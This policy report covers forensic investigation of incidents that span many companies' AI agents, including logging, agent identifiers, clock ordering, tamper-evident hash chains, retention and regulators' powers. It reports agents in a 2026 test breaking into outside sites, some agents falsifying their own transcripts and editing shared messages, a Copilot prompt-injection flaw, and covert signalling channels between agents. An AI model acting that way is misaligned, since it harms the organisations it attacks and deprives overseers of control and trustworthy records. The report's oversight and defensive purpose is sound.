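An inquiry into many companies' agents would need each agent's transcript, the matching records from every service the agent used, and labels that connect the two. Clocks accurate to about 10 milliseconds would be enough to put most interactions between agents in order, and computers in data centres can already keep time that well. The labels are less developed. A standard for passing a trace identifier between companies has existed since 2020, but the conventions for describing agents' actions are unfinished, and companies have no common way to identify an agent or its operator. The records must also be kept until investigators request them, and some developers delete them after 30 days or never store them.

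### What each company would keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and works back to the evidence that could confirm each one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of 23 experts and focuses on attacks. It adds records of memory, delegation and messages between agents. The table combines the two lists and suggests who could keep each record.

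| Record | Who could keep it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log of inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs | Deployer | What the agent knew, and whether an instruction came from its user, a web page or another agent |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the software around it | Developer and deployer | Whether something changed shortly before the failure, and what to load for a re-run |
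| Permissions and approvals | Deployer | Whether the agent exceeded its authority, and whether a person approved the action |
| Memory reads and writes | Deployer | When a false entry got into the agent's memory, and which later actions relied on it |
| Tool calls, replies and errors | Deployer and service provider | Whether the agent misused a tool or the tool failed |
| Identifiers for the agent, its operator and whoever gave it the task | Deployer and service provider | Whose agent acted, and on whose behalf |
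| Messages between agents, with identifiers and time stamps | Every party | Which events could have affected which others |

A 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows why investigators need activity logs. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. These failures need different repairs. A record of the model's reasoning might show which one occurred, although written reasoning does not always match how a model reached its decision.

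Investigators need version records because developers change their systems often. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company thought several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause this. The next month xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone changed its standing instructions. An investigator who checked only which model Grok was running could have missed the cause.

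On permissions, Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy an agent's design allows from the autonomy it had at the time. A company's policy may require a person to approve all new code, but investigators need to know whether someone pressed "approve" for the code in question. Even a complete log may not show this clearly. If an agent operates a website by clicking, its log may record only the position of each click, so investigators also need a copy of the page to see which button was there.

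When an agent saves notes between tasks, an error can appear months after its cause. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page in January and saves a false bank account number in its notes. In August, during another task, it pays an invoice to that account. The August transcript shows the agent retrieving the number from its notes, but investigators would need a record of the January write to learn where the number came from.

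Deployers and service providers should both record tool use, because they see different parts of it. The deployer's log can show why an agent placed an order, and the shop's log shows what was in the basket before and after. Some facts appear in neither log. For example, a log of browser screenshots may not reveal that a user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

### Whose agent was it?

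Hugging Face's logs of the July break-in did not show whose agents had carried it out. An agent identifier is a label that a deployer attaches to an agent's requests so that the receiving service can record it. Chan and colleagues describe three design choices: which outputs carry the label, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an AI agent was involved. Investigators need to be able to trace the label at least to the operator.

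The label can also point to an "agent card", a file that describes the agent, its permissions, its developer, its deployer and its user. Services could record the identifier without storing the card, then ask the deployer for the card after an incident. This would keep users' names out of most logs.

Agents can pass tasks to other agents, so investigators also need the chain of delegation back to the person or program that started the task. They need to know whether each agent used a person's account or its own. If an agent deletes files through an employee's account, the file service may record only that the employee deleted them.

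Anyone can copy a plain label, so the deployer should sign it cryptographically. The deployer signs with a secret key, and the service checks the signature with the matching public key. An outsider who copies the label cannot sign new requests without the secret key.

Identifiers work best for agents that follow the rules. In July the agents attacked Hugging Face from a customer's application on Modal, so an identifier attached there might have led to Modal's customer instead of OpenAI. Services could refuse requests that carry no valid identifier, as Chan and colleagues suggest, but an agent with stolen credentials might still get in. People can also run downloadable models without a deployer. The compute provider knows who paid if they rent the computers, but investigators may have only a network address if they own them.

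### An error of 800 milliseconds

Once investigators know which records belong together, they have to put them in chronological order. Agents can react to one another in less than a second, so even small clock errors can make that order wrong.

Suppose Birch, the company with the online file store, now has an agent that manages the store. At 14:20 Cobalt's agent tells Birch's agent that folder 7 is obsolete. Birch's agent deletes the folder and tells both customers. Aster's agent, which needed the folder, then cancels a batch of orders. Birch's and Aster's clocks are right, but Cobalt's is 800 milliseconds fast.

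| True time (seconds after 14:20) | Event | Time stamp in the log | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.000 | Cobalt's agent sends message A: folder 7 is obsolete | 5.800 | 1 |
| 5.050 | Birch's agent receives message A | 5.050 | 2 |
| 5.350 | Birch's agent deletes the folder | 5.350 | 3 |
| 5.360 | Birch's agent sends message B to both customers: folder 7 is gone | 5.360 | 4 |
| 5.410 | Aster's agent receives message B | 5.410 | 5 |
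| 5.410 | Cobalt's agent receives message B | 6.210 | 5 |
| 5.710 | Aster's agent cancels the orders | 5.710 | 6 |

When investigators sort these entries by time stamp, Cobalt's message comes after both the deletion and the cancelled orders. If Birch's log shows only that some message arrived, Cobalt's message looks like a late comment on a folder that Birch's agent had already deleted for its own reasons.

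The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order such events without clocks in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). Event a happened before event b if any of these is true:

- the same agent did both, and did a first
- a is the sending of a message, and b is the receipt of that message
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b

In the example, a chain runs from Cobalt's message through the deletion and message B to the cancelled orders, so the sequence of these events is certain no matter how wrong the clocks are. No chain links Cobalt's receipt of message B to the cancelled orders in either direction. Lamport calls such events concurrent because neither could have affected the other through the recorded messages.

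The last column of the table shows a counter that Lamport proposed for recording this order as events happen. Each agent adds one to its counter at every event and includes the count in every message. An agent that receives a higher count than its own first raises its counter to match, then adds one. If event a happened before event b, a has the lower count. But a lower count doesn't establish that a happened before b, because two unrelated events can also have different counts.

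Messages in both directions also show roughly how far apart two clocks are. Cobalt's stamp for sending message A is 750 milliseconds later than Birch's stamp for receiving it. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so Cobalt's clock must be at least 750 milliseconds ahead of Birch's. Cobalt's stamp for receiving message B from Birch is 850 milliseconds later than Birch's stamp for sending it, so Cobalt's clock can be at most 850 milliseconds ahead. The true offset of 800 milliseconds lies between the two. This method serves the same purpose as daisy chaining but doesn't need a shared disturbance such as a short circuit.

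All of this depends on matching each sent message to the right received one, so both logs must record the same identifier for each message. Even when the messages are matched correctly, a chain shows only that one event could have influenced another.

### Messages that nobody logged

Lamport pointed out that the method can put events in the wrong order. For example, a person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The first request led to the second, but the computers have no record of the call and may put the second request first.

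Agents can create the same gap. Suppose Cobalt's agent writes "folder 7 is obsolete" in a shared online document instead of sending a message, and Birch's agent reads it there. If neither company logs what its agent does in the document, no record connects the two agents, and the deletion appears to have no outside cause.

The company that hosts the document may then have the only evidence. To restore the link, its log must show who wrote and who read each version. If the service numbers the versions and records which one each reader received, the order is certain even if its clock is wrong. Reads can easily go unrecorded, because there are many of them and some large cloud services don't log them in detail by default. A saved copy of the document would show what Cobalt's agent wrote, but not whether Birch's agent saw it.

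In the July break-in, OpenAI ran the service that held the agents' message board, so it could copy the board. If each agent had belonged to a different company and another company had run the service, no company's transcripts would have contained the whole conversation. A joint inquiry should therefore promptly ask every service the agents shared to preserve its records, including services that nobody thinks of as a way to send messages.

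Some channels may leave no usable record. For example, agents could agree to signal through file names or the timing of their requests. Investigators could then look for indirect evidence, such as two agents using the same unusual phrase or password, but this would be weaker than a logged message.

### Standards for labels between companies

The best-established standard for trace identifiers is *Trace Context* (2021) from W3C, which maintains many of the web's technical standards. It first became an official recommendation in February 2020, according to W3C's *Trace Context publication history*. The standard adds a line to each web request with a 32-character identifier for the whole chain of requests and a 16-character identifier for the current request. Each participating service passes on the long identifier and replaces the short one with its own.

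For the business trip, an investigator could search the logs of the travel firm, the airline and the payment company for one long identifier and find every related entry. The short identifiers would show which request led to which.

The standard was designed for finding faults in software, and it has several gaps as a source of evidence. A company may start a new identifier when a request arrives from outside, to protect privacy or security, and this breaks the chain between companies. Many companies also record only a sample of requests. If three companies each record a random 10%, all three will have records of only 0.1% of the chains that pass through them. The first company can set a flag in the request to show that it probably kept a record, so that later companies can keep theirs too, but they are free to ignore it. W3C also warns that attackers can forge identifiers, so a trace identifier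 has to be used with a signed agent identifier, not instead of one.

A trace identifier connects log entries but does not describe them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names for details such as the AI provider, the tool an agent called and the tool's reply. Common names could let investigators search many companies' logs in the same way. The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists one version that renamed the field for the AI provider. Two versions later, it lists the first conventions for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the AI conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August. Companies can already use them, but each log should state which version it follows.

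The protocols agents use to communicate could carry the labels too. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, has identifiers for tasks and conversations, and its documentation recommends passing on W3C's trace identifiers. Pustozerova and colleagues list it among several emerging standards whose exact content and requirements are not yet settled.

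Work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how agents could log their actions "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". But they limited the first effort to agents inside a business, leaving out external agents from untrusted sources, which investigators must identify in an inquiry like Hugging Face's.

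According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration was still only planned as of November. NIST says many vendors are already building registries and credentials for agents. But without a shared standard, one vendor's identifier may be unusable in another company's service. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the federal government also had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

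### Clock rules in financial markets

Financial regulators have investigated programs that react to one another across many companies. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading programs had responded to one another's orders on several exchanges. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint findings on 30 September, almost five months later. They had no single record of orders across all the exchanges and had to combine data from many sources.

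The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that receives reports of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options. In 2012 it ordered exchanges to create the database, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The European Union set its own clock rules under MiFID II, a law on financial markets that took effect in January 2018.

| Rules | Who or what they cover | Largest clock error allowed |
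|---|---|---|
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | Exchanges | 100 microseconds |
| | Brokers' automated systems | 50 milliseconds |
| | Orders that people handle manually | 1 second |
| EU MiFID II | The fastest exchanges and high-frequency traders | 100 microseconds |
| | Slower exchanges and most other electronic trading | 1 millisecond |
| | Trading by voice | 1 second |

Both sets of rules require more accurate clocks from participants that act faster. Even so, the US limit for brokers is too loose to establish the sequence of many events. Two brokers' timestamps must differ by more than 100 milliseconds to show for certain which event came first. Before approving the plan, the SEC estimated that this limit would allow fewer than one in ten unrelated events in listed shares to be sequenced correctly. Events that belong to the same trade order are easier to sequence because the audit trail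 links them through identifiers.

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost the industry about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year to run, including reporting, storing and linking orders as well as clocks. Exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's approval of the funding arrangement.

### How accurate should agents' clocks be?

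A reasonable limit on clock error for agents depends on how quickly one agent can respond to another. Let d be the shortest possible delay between one agent's action and another's response, and e the largest error allowed in any clock. Two clocks can disagree by up to 2e, so e must be less than d/2 to ensure that the timestamps put the action before the response.

For an agent, d includes the time a message takes to arrive and the time the model takes to write its next action. The speeds below are illustrative and don't account for the time a model needs to process its input, which would lengthen the delay.

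| How the response happens | Shortest delay | Each clock's error must be below |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes 50 tokens at 100 a second, and the message takes 20 milliseconds | 520 milliseconds | 260 milliseconds |
| A very fast model writes 20 tokens at 1,000 a second, and the message takes 5 milliseconds | 25 milliseconds | 12.5 milliseconds |
| A script that an agent wrote earlier responds within the same data centre | 2 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |

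A general limit of 10 milliseconds would therefore cover even very fast models. Shared services and machines that run agents' scripts would need clocks accurate to within 1 millisecond, or message identifiers that show the order without relying on clocks. The Network Time Protocol, which most computers use to set their clocks, usually keeps them accurate to within tens of milliseconds over the public internet, and can keep them within 1 millisecond on a good local network. Data centres could meet the 10-millisecond limit without special equipment, but a laptop on a home connection might not.

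An accurate clock helps only if the software timestamps each action, and the July transcripts had no such timestamps. A useful record would show when the agent sent a request, when the service received it and when the service finished the work. It would also include the clock's estimated error and when the computer last checked the clock against a reference.

### Records that an agent cannot rewrite

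In July, some agents falsified entries in their own transcripts, so these records need protection from the agents. The recording software should run on a separate computer and accept new entries without allowing changes to old ones. It should also copy each tool's reply as it arrives, before the agent can alter it. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing the agent's full context in this way, because a malicious instruction may be present only briefly and leave no trace.

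Companies can use chained hashes to make later changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different code. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the entries in a log, the company computes a hash for each entry from that entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Changing entry 500 in a hash-chained log of 1,000 entries changes its hash and the 500 that follow. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all in a moment, so the company has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If it does so every ten minutes, it can rewrite at most the last ten minutes without being caught. The hash reveals almost nothing about the entries, so the company can even publish it in a newspaper. A company called Surety began printing a hash every week in the *New York Times* in the 1990s.

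Chained hashes can't show that an entry was true when the company recorded it, or that the company recorded everything. The other party's records are a better check on both. Suppose Cobalt and Birch each store a hash of every message they exchange. Investigators can compare the two lists without reading any messages, then ask for the few whose hashes appear on only one list. Each message should include a random number, because otherwise someone could guess a short message such as "yes" and confirm the guess by computing its hash.

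This check fails if one agent controls both sides. In July, agents gained enough access to the shared service to edit its messages, so services that many agents use should also send their hashes to an outside party.

### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Agents' failures may take longer than 30 days to notice. In the July case, OpenAI discovered the link to the break-in more than seven weeks after it first saw a message board. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the earliest records by then.

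The EU's AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not specify any log fields for tool calls, memory or delegation, and that six months may be too short when an attacker plants false information gradually. The false account number from January could still be in an agent's memory in August, after the company had deleted the record of how it got there. Amendments have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

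Companies could keep different records for different periods. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that companies extend when an investigation begins, and longer storage for agents that do risky work, such as making purchases or financial decisions. Companies could keep the labels even longer because they take up little space. An entry with only identifiers, a time stamp and a hash might take 200 bytes, so a million actions a day would fill about 73 gigabytes a year. If a failure came to light late, investigators could use the labels to establish at least which agents had been in contact and when.

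OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers agreements under which the companies store no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may rule out a full investigation and suggest restricting who qualifies. Alternatively, the customer could keep the full log on its own computers while the developer keeps only labels and hashes. The customer's data would stay private, and investigators could use the hashes to check that the customer had not altered the log before handing it over.

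Keeping a record does not mean that every investigator should read it. Chan and colleagues propose varying both the level of detail and the number of records that someone can see. A joint inquiry could apply this in stages:

1. All the companies involved compare identifiers, time stamps and hashes.
2. Investigators read the relevant parts of the logs with users' names and other private details removed.
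3. If they still need identifiable records, they explain why to an independent adjudicator, who decides whether to release them.

Staged disclosure also removes an incentive for attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to trigger a report that reveals its secrets. Publishing only combined figures from many reports would help, but an attacker who submitted some of the reports could subtract their own figures and learn about the rest.

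### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Judging by the US audit trail, detailed records could cost billions of dollars, but much of that is the cost of reporting every event to a central database every day. Companies could instead keep their own records of agents and hand them over only after an incident. Storing text is cheap. At about four bytes a token, 1,300 transcripts of four million tokens each would take up roughly 21 gigabytes, about the size of the Task Force's data store for the 2003 blackout. Screenshots and copies of whole computers would need far more space. Building the recorders and removing private details would probably cost more than storage, especially for small companies. Chan and colleagues therefore want the level of detail to depend on how risky the agent's work is.

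Companies also worry about trade secrets, since logs can reveal their instructions to a model and how it reasons. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposure can lead companies to report less, and they cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. They contrast it with European aviation, where safety problems must be reported, but identifying details are removed and the law protects the people who report. Logs are also a security risk if they contain working passwords or access tokens. Pustozerova and colleagues want tokens recorded so that investigators can trace who used them, but a hash of each token would usually be enough for that and wouldn't give a thief access.

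Surveillance is the hardest objection to answer. If an agent books someone's travel, reads their email and pays their bills, its log records much of that person's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse such records. They suggest collecting less from low-risk agents and letting a trust that represents users decide who gets access. The US audit trail faced similar criticism, and in February 2025 the SEC dropped the requirement to report individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth. Most of an inquiry into agents could proceed without users' names, because investigators mainly need to know which company ran an agent and what the agent did.

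Even with these limits, companies would hold a lot of personal data, so a rule requiring full logs from every consumer's agent would be hard to justify. The case for requiring full logs of companies' internal tests is much stronger. The July runs were tests, so full records of them would have put few customers' secrets at risk.

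## What powers would a joint investigator need, and which exist?

A joint investigator would need the power to order companies to keep records, compel them to hand over evidence and answer questions, and publish findings without their consent. The US agency that investigates transport accidents has most of these powers. As of December 2026, no authority had them for failures that spread through many companies' AI agents. AI laws mostly require individual developers to report serious incidents. After the July 2026 break-in, US states, Congress, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission questioned OpenAI separately. The outside researchers who saw the most evidence did so by invitation, and OpenAI decided which weeks they could study.

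### Seven powers

An inquiry into a failure across many companies' agents may need the power to:

- order companies to preserve records before anyone knows which will matter
- compel records and interviews, which the 2003 Task Force could not do in Canada
- enter premises, which for AI could include running a deactivated model on its developer's own computers
- reach companies that merely hosted the failure or suffered from it
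- protect secrets, so that companies and their customers lose less by handing over evidence
- publish without the consent of the companies described
- require a response to each recommendation, so that nobody can ignore it as Texas power station owners did after 2011

Laws tend not to cover companies that only hosted systems involved in a failure, because those companies have usually done nothing wrong. But in July, much of Hugging Face's timeline came from logs on Modal, which had only hosted the application that the agents used.

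### Four kinds of investigator

The table compares four bodies. FERC and NERC investigate failures of the North American grid, and an expert panel investigates those in Europe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates air, marine, rail, road and pipeline accidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board reviewed major cyberattacks for the US government from 2022 until January 2025.

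| Power | FERC and NERC | European expert panel | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order preservation | Standing rules for grid recorders, plus requests | None of its own | Aircraft operators must preserve records automatically | None |
| Compel records and interviews | FERC can subpoena both, and grid companies must give NERC data | Grid companies must supply data, but others answer only to national authorities | Yes, by subpoena | No |
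| Enter premises | FERC can inspect utilities' records | No | Yes | No |
| Reach hosts and victims | Yes, if they own, operate or use the high-voltage grid | Only with national authorities' help | Yes, if they hold relevant evidence | By invitation |
| Protect secrets | Confidentiality rules | A promise of confidentiality | Legal limits on releasing trade secrets and cockpit recordings | Confidentiality rules |
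| Publish without consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Department of Homeland Security |
| Require a response | NERC can make companies report what they did about its more serious alerts | No | Only from the Secretary of Transportation, within 90 days | No |

FERC can subpoena witnesses and documents under section 307 of the Federal Power Act. Section 215, which Congress added in 2005, covers every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid. FERC's rules require all of them to give NERC the information it needs, and NERC's Rules of Procedure set out how it requests data and which of its alerts companies must answer. A power station owner that ignored a questionnaire, as many did in 2003, could now be breaking a federal rule.

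The European panel has no comparable authority. ENTSO-E set it up and invited national regulators to take part, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025). EU law requires each country to give its own regulator the power to demand information from electricity companies and to penalise them. The investigators therefore lacked these powers, which belonged to regulators with other duties, and ENTSO-E had to write to a Spanish minister for help with missing data.

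### Subpoenas and invited experts

Federal law lets NTSB staff enter an accident site, inspect relevant records and subpoena witnesses. NTSB rules also require an airline to keep the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records from the moment of the accident, even if no one has asked it to.

The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. It names manufacturers, airlines and unions as "parties", and they supply specialists who help establish the facts. Parties cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They may propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the analysis and decides the probable cause without them. In 2003, NERC similarly used experts from affected utilities but kept them off its steering group.

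An accident tested this arrangement in January 2024, when a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737-9 in flight. Two months later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had not produced records of who had last removed the panel at its factory, or given investigators the names they wanted. Boeing supplied a list of names soon after the hearing. In June the company gave journalists information about the investigation without permission. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the other evidence and said it would subpoena what it still needed.

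No subpoena could recover the factory's security video, because Boeing kept such footage for 30 days and the work was done in September 2023, more than three months before the accident. An investigator of AI agents would likewise depend on rules about how long companies keep logs.

The law also limits the effect of the NTSB's conclusions. Nobody may use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The ban does not cover investigators' purely factual records, so an embarrassing fact that a company reveals can still be used against it in court. Only the Secretary of Transportation has to respond to the NTSB's recommendations. For manufacturers and airlines, the NTSB can only publish whether they have acted on them.

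### A review board that could only ask

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021. Its members were government officials and experts from private companies. The board could not subpoena anyone, but Microsoft cooperated with it, and in April 2024 it published a report severely criticizing the company.

In this case, as in the July break-in, the victim noticed the intrusion before the company whose systems had failed did. In 2023 hackers linked to China read email that US officials kept on Microsoft's servers. The State Department discovered this from detailed logs that many other customers did not have, since Microsoft charged extra for them. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and that it had left an inaccurate explanation of the cause on its website for months, correcting it only after the board repeatedly asked about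 it.

The board's weakness was its dependence on the administration in office. The executive order required it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers had entered federal agencies through a software update, but the Department of Homeland Security assigned it a different subject first. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was still investigating Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies. Congress created the NTSB by law, so no department could shut it down on its own authority.

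### What AI laws require companies to report

The broadest powers over AI developers are in the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees them. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed adds deadlines that depend on the harm, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. They also point to its premise that nobody can reconstruct an incident from information gathered only afterwards.

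Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect before December 2027 because amendments have postponed the main requirements for such systems.

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a model's provider under Article 91. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and obtain access through a programming interface or the source code. That power is the closest legal match to METR's request that investigators be able to run the models involved. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office could not use them on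 a company that had only hosted an agent or lost data to one.

| Law | Who reports | How soon | Who may investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the most capable models, to the AI Office | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office, but only model providers |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The attorney general can sue a developer, but there is no joint investigator |
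| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | The state can seek fines from a developer, but there is no joint investigator |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors who already know how a company keeps its logs could save an investigator time, although each audit covers only one developer.

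California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and undermines the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability at the time, so it could argue that SB 53 did not require a report.

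The laws fit the invented case of Birch's file store even less well. Aster and Cobalt run agents on other companies' models, and Birch runs a storage service. None of them is a frontier developer, so none would have to report that two agents had together stopped the store for every customer. A model's developer might have to report the failure if someone died, but it might not know that its model was involved.

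Congress has not filled these gaps. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. An older bill by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a programme in the Department of Energy that, according to Blumenthal's office, would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control. In outline, all four deal with developers and their models, but a joint inquiry would also have to question hosts, service providers and victims.

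### The response to the July break-in

On 3 August, three weeks after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve evidence. In 2003, NERC had taken three days to make such a request. The attorneys general listed 11 kinds of material, including everything about the unreleased model, any earlier intrusions and any staff concerns about testing. They warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for losing evidence, and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers.

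They wrote only to OpenAI, so a host that deleted its logs after 30 days could have lost its record of 11 July by 10 August without disobeying any instruction. The US Stored Communications Act provides a partial remedy by allowing a government body to tell a communications or cloud provider to preserve records for 90 days, and to renew the request once for another 90. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, which may have sent such requests without announcing them.

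On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, the first of several from different authorities. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) contains 16 requests. One requires OpenAI to identify every network, website, account and device that its models used in the intrusion. The answer would give investigators a list of other companies to approach. If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must say who destroyed it, when and why.

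Other instructions show that the subpoena was written for ordinary business documents. Alabama asked for every page as a letter-size image, with no more than 1,000 images to a folder, alongside searchable text. A transcript of four million tokens would fill about 6,000 such pages, so if OpenAI produced 1,300 of them, they would fill 7.8 million pages in 7,800 folders. Alabama can agree to another format, and would have to if it wanted to analyse the transcripts. It also asked for materials about the unreleased model, but did not ask to run it.

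California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, also opened an investigation (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

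The FTC's investigation is the nearest thing to a joint one. On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) adds that the agency planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas. But the agency is looking for violations of consumer protection law, and has asked for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as records of incidents. It could determine whether the companies misled their customers without combining several companies' logs into one timeline.

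Members of Congress mostly asked questions. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, one from each party, requested a briefing from OpenAI, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A week later dozens of members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic, though a letter from individual members cannot compel an answer. Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) reported that neither reply had met the members' standard of openness. Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs they had asked for, or disclosed how often its models had reached the internet without permission during tests.

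A Senate subcommittee can go further because it can issue subpoenas. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in September that Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management was investigating the breach. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

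The White House created a "Super Intelligence Force", which in October announced that AI companies must immediately report and repair incidents. Curi does not name a law that would enforce this requirement. OpenAI and other developers had also accepted a nonbinding framework that includes independent audits.

### The European inquiry

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. By early September the Commission was looking into an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents allegedly took over a German website in May. The Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

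By October the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

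*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU.

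Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped from internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission might argue that a test met that description once agents attacked a working website, even though OpenAI had not intended it to. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, was already on the market, the exemption is more plausible for the unreleased model than for Sol. If a court accepts the exemption in full, the AI Office could have no power over the kind of test in which the best-documented agent incident began.

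### When evidence lies in several countries

Agents can cross borders in a single request. Besides the German website, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States. By 30 September, the company had sent notices about misaligned activity to 100 outside organisations. Pustozerova and colleagues list how to handle agents that operate in several jurisdictions as an open legal question.

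The 2003 Task Force handled such a case even though it relied on consent in Canada. This worked tolerably well because both governments had created the inquiry and the companies had to keep running a shared grid. AI companies may not share a system like that, and some of their governments are rivals.

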